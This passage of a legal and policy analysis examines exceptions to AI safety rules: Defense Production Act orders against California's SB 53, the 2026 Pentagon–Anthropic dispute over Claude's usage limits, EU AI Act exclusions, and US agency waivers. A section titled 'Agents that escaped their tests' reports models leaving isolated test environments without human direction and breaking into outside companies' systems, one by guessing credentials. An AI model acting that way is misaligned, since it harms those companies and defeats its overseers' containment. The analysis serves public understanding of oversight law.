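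California objected that the federal government should not be able to create the changed circumstances on which it relies. Wilson answered that in earlier cases on this point the government was a defendant trying to escape duties, whereas here it was a plaintiff taking on more responsibility. That is true of the government, but Sable, which had asked for the order, escaped the Fire Marshal's conditions.

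California immediately appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where the government's brief was due on 16 October. Legal experts told Goldberg that they could not recall any federal appeals court deciding whether the Act can preempt state laws on energy projects. The Fire Marshal also asked Wilson to reconsider, arguing that the pipeline lies within one state and that federal law therefore leaves its supervision to that state. Wilson had not ruled on the request as of November, according to the Clearinghouse.

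### A model due in thirty days

Suppose a large AI company has finished training a new model but has not finished testing it. On 1 June the Defense Department places a priority order for a working copy on its own servers by 30 June, for planning cyber operations. In the safety framework that it publishes under California's SB 53, the company promises eight weeks of tests for dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company uses a new model. (The Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic, but in order to remove limits on how the military could use a model, which is a different problem from a deadline.)

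The company may not have to accept the delivery date. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier that cannot deliver on time must say so and offer the earliest date it can meet. The company could offer late July, but officials would answer that it can copy the files in an afternoon. The date would move, avoiding a conflict with state law, if a legal duty to test counts as being unable to deliver, but not if only physical inability counts.

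If it stands, the company's lawyers face much the same question under SB 53 as under the Office's test for conflict preemption, because SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. In both cases, the question is which duties the company cannot meet while also delivering on 30 June.

| Duty under SB 53 | Can the company meet it and the deadline? |
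|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, it already has |
| Follow the framework | Not as written, because the tests take eight weeks |
| Publish any change to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Yes |
| Publish a report on a new model when releasing it to others | Yes, with parts removed for national security |
| Include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk | Yes, by summarising the tests it has done |
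| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using its models internally | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, unless the incident is classified |
| Make no misleading statements about its risks or its compliance | Yes |
| Protect employees who report serious dangers | Yes |

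Only the duty to follow the framework conflicts with the deadline, and the company may be able to remove that conflict by amending the framework to shorten testing whenever a federal order sets a date. If it published the change with its reasons, it could obey both the order and California law. A court applying the test strictly could then hold that nothing in SB 53 had been displaced, even though the model would reach the military after four weeks of testing instead of eight.

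The result would be different if SB 53 itself required eight weeks of tests. The company could not rewrite a statute, so the state's rule would conflict with the order and would have to yield if the order was valid. Stricter state requirements protect people better in ordinary times, but a federal order could then override more of the law's protections.

Secrecy would cause more conflicts than the deadline would. If the order forbids the company to reveal that the military has the model, the company can still publish its report, because SB 53 allows a developer to redact its published documents to protect national security. That permission doesn't extend to incident reports. If the model malfunctioned dangerously on a classified network, federal secrecy law would stop the company from telling the state and would override the state reporting duty for that incident.

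Officials might be able to avoid the conflict test by using the Office's other route and writing into the order that SB 53 does not apply. On the Office's reasoning, the company could then skip the tests and the public report, even if it had time for both. Wilson's ruling doesn't clearly go that far, since the preemption he described covers state laws that conflict with running the pipeline. California would argue that an official cannot make a law into an obstacle by calling it one. That argument would be strongest in defense of the duty not to mislead, since delivering a model never requires a company to lie about it.

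Immunity matters if the company skips the tests without changing its framework. California's Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the company would argue that it failed to test because it was complying with the order. That defense would probably succeed under the broad reading of the immunity clause. It might succeed even for a duty the company had time to meet, if the company could show that the rush "indirectly" caused the failure. The Office noticed this possibility but left it undecided. Under the narrow reading from *Hercules*, the clause covers only claims by customers whose orders had lower priority, so the state could collect its penalty.

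Neither reading would protect a company that cut its tests short to fill a government order but kept telling the public it tests every model for eight weeks. The company could disclose that the order was the reason for the shorter tests. If the order was secret, it would have to stay silent or withdraw the promise.

The example assumes that the company didn't want the order. A developer eager to release a model could follow Sable and ask officials for an order with an early date. The text of the immunity clause doesn't distinguish between a company that fought an order and one that requested it. A court could still consider the request when deciding whether the company's failure resulted from the order, or whether the company sought the order to avoid the tests.

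## Compelling a company to drop its own safeguards: the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026

Unlike Sable, which asked the government for an order, Anthropic was threatened with one. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude to the military without two limits in its contracts. One barred mass surveillance of Americans, and the other barred lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets without a human decision. Hegseth never issued the order. Instead he used two procurement statutes to shut Anthropic out of Pentagon work, and the two courts that reviewed his decisions reached opposite results.

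### Limits that existed only in a contract

US intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set out this undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

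Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, monitors how customers use it, and makes them accept a usage policy. The military had looser rules than ordinary customers, including permission to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Its monitoring tool could not block requests or report to Anthropic, which could not see what the military asked Claude to do. The military's policy always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only as contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

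No statute required Anthropic's two limits, whereas SB 53 gives OpenAI's release framework some legal backing. Anthropic could have given up the limits by signing a different contract, without a legal waiver or any of the findings or conditions that the Habitats Directive demands. The case therefore tests whether officials can make a developer abandon a safeguard it adopted by choice, and can't settle whether they may excuse a developer from a safety law.

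### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum required similar wording in every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. Amodei also published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Michael complained to reporters about Anthropic.

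At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that other vendors had never raised them, and that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, on the ground that Anthropic was essential to national security. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, and the government did not dispute it in court.

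Amodei refused in a public statement two days later. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He said Anthropic would continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months. His formal letters, dated 3 March, reached the company on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

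### Each side's case

The government argued that the military answers to an elected president and to the law, and that a supplier who can forbid lawful uses gains some command authority. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Under that arrangement, an officer might need the company's permission in the middle of an operation.

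Officials also said they could no longer trust Anthropic. Nobody can fully inspect how a model works, and the military depends on the vendor for each new version, so Anthropic could build its own moral views into a model without telling anyone. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during an active military operation. By the time the courts took up the case, the United States was at war with Iran, and the government argued that judges should not force it to keep an unwanted supplier in wartime.

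Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it believed that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law did not anticipate. Lawfully held data reveals much more once a machine can combine separate pieces of it for millions of people. The company also feared that Claude would collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei said that the limits came from knowing how the models behave, not from second-guessing the department's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

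The government's strongest argument is about who should decide. A company's terms of service are a poor way to settle how a democracy uses weapons, even if the terms are sensible, because voters can't remove the company's managers. But "all lawful uses" is a sufficient limit only if the law is adequate, and Anthropic argues that the law on surveillance isn't. Both arguments are reasons for Congress to set the rules, and it had not set detailed ones for either use.

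The claim about trust held up less well in Lin's court. She found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought a role in approving operations, apart from the usage limits and the offer to consider exceptions. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the use his colleague had questioned. Anthropic also showed, without contradiction, that it cannot alter or switch off a model once the military has it. By summer the government had retreated from its claim about a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model.

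It is unclear how much the limit on autonomous weapons would have constrained the Pentagon. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military said humans make the final decisions in that conflict. If so, the limit barred little that the military was then doing, though a department planning future weapons could still reasonably object to a supplier's veto.

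### Could the Act have compelled Claude?

The day after the meeting, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, published an analysis of the threat, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). It distinguished a demand for the existing model on new terms from a demand that Anthropic retrain it.

Both would go beyond an ordinary priority order for a service everyone else can buy. The Pentagon would have needed either Title I's power to make a company accept a contract or its power to allocate goods and services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Governments have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court whose work Rozenshtein draws on.

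For the existing model, the government would argue that Claude without the usage policy is still the same product, with the same weights and abilities. Only the terms of sale change, which the words "upon such conditions" seem to cover. The facts that Lin later found undisputed help this argument, because if the two limits existed only as written terms, deleting them would leave the software unchanged.

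Anthropic would answer that it doesn't offer Claude without limits to anyone. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms. But the department can direct otherwise, so the rules offer limited protection. Anthropic's statutory argument is stronger. Some agencies believe they can force a company to make things it doesn't ordinarily supply, but Baker objects that Congress would have had to state such a power clearly. The major questions doctrine, which three justices relied on in the tariff case, supports Baker's objection.

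Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation clause favoured the government on this question, though he quoted another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who thought neither side had "a slam dunk". The Office of Legal Counsel's broad reading of "allocate" and Judge Wilson's ruling in the Sable case have since strengthened the government's position slightly. But Sable is a pipeline company that wants to pump oil, so its case is a weak comparison for a software company that objects to the terms of its own licence.

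The government would find it much harder to compel Anthropic to retrain Claude, because a retrained Claude looks like a new product, which Anthropic would have to build against its will. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, which could describe retraining a model.

In 2015 and 2016 the FBI asked courts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had not granted that authority. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, which fills procedural gaps, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly lets the government compel companies. The government would therefore have a stronger case than the FBI did, but it would also face a First Amendment argument that the Apple litigation left unsettled. If training a model involves editorial choices, an order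 to strip out its values could force a company to express views it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends.

In practice, the two demands might merge. If Claude's training made it refuse a lawful military task, a new contract would not give the Pentagon what it wanted, and officials would have to ask for a different model. To justify excluding Anthropic, the government later stressed that the company builds restrictions into Claude itself. Proving that would make it harder for the government to argue under the Defense Production Act that removing the restrictions leaves the product unchanged.

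No court decided any of this, because Hegseth did not invoke the Act. If he had, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest, since refusal can be a crime, and within days asked a judge to suspend the order. Rozenshtein pointed out that the threat could work without reaching a court if the uncertainty made the company give in. Anthropic did not give in, and the threat then became evidence against the government. Lin reasoned that an order under the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear that it would sabotage the military's systems.

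### Two designation statutes

Hegseth sent Anthropic two letters because he relied on two laws. Congress wrote both laws to keep compromised technology out of government systems, but differences between them affected the outcome.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What kind of interference | Sabotage, malicious functions or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or otherwise manipulating a product |
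| What officials can do | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | Bar a supplier from an agency's contracts and from subcontracts on its work |
| Required finding | Necessary for national security, with no less intrusive measure reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | No advance notice in the statute | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the need is urgent |
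| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) opens by accepting that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and Anthropic did not ask either court to make the Pentagon buy Claude. The brief objects that officials skipped the ordinary procurement rules and instead used a law against saboteurs. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the designation, and was still the only one in September.

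### Rulings for Anthropic in California

On 26 March Lin blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Northern District of California, 2026) left open whether Claude was safe for the disputed uses, and let the Pentagon stop using it. She objected that officials had gone much further. Under Trump's ban, the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and under Hegseth's, a defence contractor would have lost its military work for using Claude in a customer service chatbot. She thought Anthropic was likely to prove that the government was punishing it for criticising the government in the press.

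Her final judgment of 27 August rested on several grounds:

- **Free speech.** Officials retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. Michael's memo gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason why the risk had risen.
- **Due process.** The government gave Anthropic no hearing before acting and showed no urgency that would excuse this.
- **The statute.** Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply chain risk, and section 3252 gave Hegseth no power to impose a general boycott on contractors. The record also lacked any account of less intrusive measures.
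- **Arbitrary decision-making.** The government's whole written justification was a four-page memo that Michael completed after Trump and Hegseth had announced the bans.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures. Her judgment set aside the designation, the contractor ban, and steps that other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's directive. She refused the government's request to suspend the judgment for seven days.

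The government's conduct after the designation weakened its case. Officials kept negotiating with Anthropic, and by April they were discussing how to use its new Mythos model. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to deploy it. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would work so closely with a suspected saboteur, although a department can want one product from a company and distrust another.

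### Rulings for the government in Washington

The section 4713 case went straight to the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend that designation while they considered the case. Their order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) did not decide the merits, but weighed the harm to each side. Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, although the judges noted that its refusal had also brought it new customers. Suspending the designation would have meant "judicial management" of how the military obtained vital AI during a war. The judges gave the government's interest more weight, but scheduled the case for a quick hearing.

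At that hearing, in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao emphasised how unpredictable AI models are, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability was also Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. It can support both a vendor's limits on risky uses and a buyer's decision to avoid the vendor, but it is an odd reason to demand the model without limits.

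On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and the dispute over the military operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it. The majority rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision.

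Some of the disagreement between the courts comes from differences in the statutes. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary", which is a hard word to apply to an American company that openly insists on contract terms. Section 4713 refers to a "person", which certainly includes such a company. Lin's ruling on the definition in section 3252 is therefore compatible with the majority's reading of section 4713.

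Their free speech rulings are harder to reconcile because they concern the same events. Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, while Lin held that officials would not have acted as they did without the public criticism. Michael's memo supports both accounts, since it lists the company's insistence on its terms and its conduct in the press. The timing better supports Lin's account. Anthropic's limits were already in place while the Pentagon cleared and praised the company, and nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the quarrel became public. The majority can answer that the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses was new, so the old limits became a problem only when the Pentagon changed its policy.

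The section 4713 ruling could affect more than contract terms. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk. If refusals that a developer openly trains into a model can be grounds for exclusion, the same reasoning might cover refusals that few people oppose, such as Claude's refusal to help make biological weapons. An agency head would still have to find the exclusion necessary, and might never want to do so for a weapons safeguard, but the choice would be the official's.

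### The appeals

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the court's refusal in December to overturn the Campbell decision is at least consistent with his view.

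The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal in April to wait for the Washington ruling. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* still listed the appeal as open in October. A Ninth Circuit decision could create a conflict between two appeals courts over free speech, which would make Supreme Court review more likely.

For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own work and from the work contractors do for it, while Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's other business from the wider bans. Anthropic has kept both limits, but they don't apply when the military uses another company's model. Rozenshtein wrote in February that other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. A government that can buy from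 other companies has less need to compel any of them, and a safeguard that only one company adopts does little to limit what that government can do.

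## Exceptions already written into AI rules

No law required Anthropic's two limits, so the Pentagon did not need an exception clause to demand that the company drop them. Laws that do impose duties on AI often include exceptions. Most of these excuse users of AI, such as armies, police forces and government departments. Few affect the duties of companies that build frontier models, and the most important one for those companies is a clause that EU lawmakers wrote to protect research.

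### Military and national security uses in Europe

Under Article 2(3), the EU AI Act does not cover AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor. A supplier can conclude for itself, without official confirmation, that its system qualifies, and a regulator or court will examine the question only if someone disputes it. The exclusion sets no other conditions.

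The word "exclusively" is the main limit. Software that only an army uses to find targets is outside the Act, but if the supplier also sells it to city police, their use of it must comply. *Recital 24*, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, justifies the exclusion by citing the EU treaty article that leaves national security to member states and the special character of defence policy, which is subject to public international law.

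*The AI Act National Security Exception*, a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the Act's exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law and that a future ruling could narrow it. In *Privacy International* (2020), for example, the CJEU held that a government could not take telecoms companies' duties outside EU law simply by citing national security. The post also questions whether anyone can reliably separate national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it covers. An interior ministry that tracks extremists, for instance, is arguably protecting both.

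The exclusion in paragraph 3 mentions only AI systems, whereas the research exclusions in the same article mention "AI systems or AI models". Frontier developers' duties attach to models, so a company that sells one model to both a European army and the public keeps all its duties for that model. A model built only for a defence ministry is a harder case. Read literally, the Act's duties still apply to it, but the same paragraph protects member states' powers over national security, and a government would surely cite that if the Commission asked to inspect a classified model.

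### The research exclusions

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research in two ways. Paragraph 6 exempts systems and models "specifically developed" and put into service "for the sole purpose of ...". Paragraph 8 exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, but this work must still follow other EU law, and testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. Recital 25 justifies the exemptions as supporting innovation and respecting freedom of science.

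Paragraph 6 is the narrower of the two. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, an analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, emphasises the words "specifically" and "sole". A general-purpose model that also drafts emails and writes product code was not built only for science. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, which regulates small experiments under controlled conditions more lightly than research aimed at a product. By that comparison, a model trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception would be exempt, but a model that a company uses to improve its next commercial model would not. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since some pure science, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, is done on a very large scale.

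The more important question about paragraph 8 is when testing ends. Pistillo argues that it ends when a company starts using its model internally, even if the public never gets access, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a provider's own use. Recital 97 supports this argument because it treats a model as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service.

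This argument has two difficulties. The definition refers to own use "in the Union", and the leading American developers do much of their internal work elsewhere, though Pistillo thinks that sending a system's output to European staff might be enough to meet the definition. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could claim that exemption for an internal coding assistant, but less easily for a model that breaks into another company's servers.

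### Agents that escaped their tests

That situation arose in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their isolated test environment without human direction and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (MLex, 2026). Anthropic then reported that Claude had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as permitted under the test.

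The Commission's AI Office asked more than 30 AI providers for information, its first formal step under its new powers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the Office judged these insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

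The companies' best defence is paragraph 8. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly" does not cover development and testing, and calls it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both statements.

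Scannell's reading fits the Act's text better. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for its "intended purpose", and nobody intended these models to attack Hugging Face. The laboratory comparison explains why the law should cover escapes, but doesn't show that the law does. The sentence on real-world testing supports the Commission a little more, at least where a developer knowingly let a test model reach the live internet. It fits less well where a model broke through a barrier meant to contain it.

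The Commission has a stronger argument about timing. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. If a company later releases the model in the EU, the Commission could ask whether the company managed the risks during development, and an escape would be strong evidence that it had not. This argument doesn't require anyone to call the escape a release, but it fails if the company never releases the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can also say they have shut down one model and are using another.

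The Commission seems already to have relied on its broader reading. It acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If paragraph 8 fully exempted such tests, no report would have been due. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to managing risk before release, but the Code is voluntary and cannot widen the Act's scope.

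Legislators disagree more about what the Act already covers than about what it should cover. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that it would need updating if the exemption is as broad as companies might claim. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would decide case by case. Lagodinsky said this did not provide enough legal certainty. Until a court rules, each developer decides whether its testing is exempt, and the Commission can object only after something has gone wrong. The unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people when its powers began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

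### A derogation for high-risk systems

Article 46 of the EU AI Act is much closer to the exception clauses in environmental law, because someone must apply for the exemption and a regulator must decide whether to grant it. Before a company sells a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or controls part of a power grid, it must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 46 lets a national regulator allow a specific system onto its country's market while that check is still under way.

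A regulator may authorise a system before its assessment is finished for exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of "key industrial and infrastructural assets". The authorisation must be temporary, and the company must finish the assessment without undue delay. The regulator must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the exception gives the company more time to prove that its system is safe enough but doesn't allow it to sell one that isn't.

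The regulator must inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the country and the company, then decides whether the authorisation is justified. If the Commission finds it unjustified, the regulator must withdraw it. In urgent enough situations, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system and request authorisation during or after the use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. Few of the American clauses have this kind of outside check.

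Article 46 allows exceptions only to Article 43, which governs conformity assessments, and only for "specific high-risk AI systems", so it does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. The systemic-risk duties on frontier developers are in a separate chapter with no equivalent clause. The national regulators who grant Article 46 authorisations also have no authority over general-purpose models, which the Commission alone supervises, as Recital 31 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms.

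If a national regulator used Article 46 to let a hospital start using an emergency triage system early, the developer of the frontier model it was built on would still have to assess the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents to the Commission. Article 46 would not let a government exempt its national AI champion from those duties on the ground that the company was a key industrial asset.

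Article 46 has little effect for now because Regulation 2026/1744, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery. The legislators explained that compliance would have cost more than they expected because technical standards were late and member states had not set up their authorities and assessment bodies in time.

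These are reasonable grounds for delay. But the postponement excused every provider in Europe at once, without an application or a finding of necessity, which Article 46 would not have allowed. It shows that legislators can postpone a safeguard they find inconvenient.

The Omnibus also lets the AI Office run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which companies try out new products. It is for AI systems that the Office supervises, including those built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer. Under the Act's existing sandbox rules, a participant that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith does not face fines under the Act. This is the closest the Act comes to giving frontier developers a licence to experiment, although it covers their AI systems and not the underlying models.

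### When a large model counts as safe

One clause, Article 52 of the AI Act, can lift the frontier duties for a named model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations has the capabilities that bring systemic-risk duties. The developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Commission decides, and it can reject insufficiently supported arguments.

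Article 52 allows an exception for low risk, not urgent need. A developer could use it for a very large model that only forecasts the weather, if such a model counted as general-purpose at all, but not by arguing that a Chinese competitor was three months behind. Low risk is harder to argue for a more capable model, so the companies nearest the front of a race would benefit least.

The Act also exempts developers who publish their models under free and open-source licences from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. European law is stricter here than the White House's testing framework, which excludes open models however capable they are.

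### State laws and federal contracts

California's SB 53 lifts any duty that "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. This exception could matter a great deal, because the developer is a party to the contract and no California official has to agree that there is a conflict. The state's Attorney General could contest the developer's interpretation in court, but only if the contract is public enough for anyone to know about it.

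SB 53's exception applies only where a federal contract "strictly" conflicts with the law, so a contract that merely makes compliance expensive or slow would not qualify. The clause is still generous to developers, because state law normally yields to federal law, and a contract for services is not a law. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court did let a federal contractor escape state liability for a helicopter's design, but only where the state's rule conflicted significantly with federal interests. SB 53 does not require a developer to show that kind of conflict.

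The concession lets the two parties to a contract affect what a state requires. If the Pentagon and a developer agreed on a term that forbids sharing test results on a military version of a model outside the department, the developer could stop reporting those results to California without anyone having to show that secrecy was necessary. A legislator could argue that the state shouldn't obstruct national defence and would otherwise face a lawsuit it might lose. Limiting the concession to classified work would have served the same purpose.

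SB 53 also has a more careful exception for federal rules. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting as an acceptable substitute if its standards are roughly equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it also violates SB 53. This is a better model for an exception than the contract clause because the company replaces one safeguard with another of similar strength, and a public official has to confirm that the two are comparable.

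New York rewrote its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, so similar disputes about federal contracts are likely to arise there. The Act must give way to any valid federal statute it conflicts with, whether or not it says so. If it conflicts with a federal contract, a New York court would look to the Act's wording and, if that did not settle the matter, to *Boyle*. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also exempted accredited colleges and universities doing academic research. That exemption was narrower than Europe's, since a company could not claim it for its own testing.

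### Waivers for federal agencies

The federal government has more waivers in its AI rules than either state has, but they mostly excuse the government itself. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, train staff to oversee them and give people a way to appeal.

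An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of these safeguards for a particular application. The officer must first assess the risks of that system in its context and find in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must then track the waiver, report it to the OMB and publish a summary. These conditions are good as written, but the same officer is also responsible for speeding up the agency's use of AI, and no outsider has to approve the decision. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems.

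The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires a group of senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review that checks whether the weapon complies with the law of war. Unlike most of the other clauses, the directive therefore specifies in advance which safeguard remains in force during an emergency.

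Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 demands "all lawful uses" wording in contracts and asks officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, quotes its central claim that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board to address whatever slows the department's adoption of AI. The board can waive requirements that no statute imposes, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the obstacles.

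The directive requires someone to claim an urgent military need for a particular weapon, while the strategy treats delay as reason enough for an exception and applies to any AI project. The strategy's claim that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment may be correct for a logistics tool, where a mistake costs money and a delay costs more. It is much harder to accept as a general rule, because the harm from imperfect alignment depends on what a system can do, and the department wants the most capable systems.

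The board may waive only non-statutory rules, so it cannot waive safeguards that Congress has written into law. The defence bill enacted in December 2025 requires the department to create a framework for assessing its major AI systems, covering testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. It also increases congressional oversight of autonomous weapons. But Congress left the department to write the framework, and Kraus suspects that it will be less safety-oriented than the statute implies. The department could therefore avoid strict requirements without needing a waiver.

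### NSPM-11

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026, three days after his order on frontier models. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum that had, among other things, directed the Commerce Department to test whether models could automate the development of other models. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticizes the memorandum for paying lip service to civil liberties.

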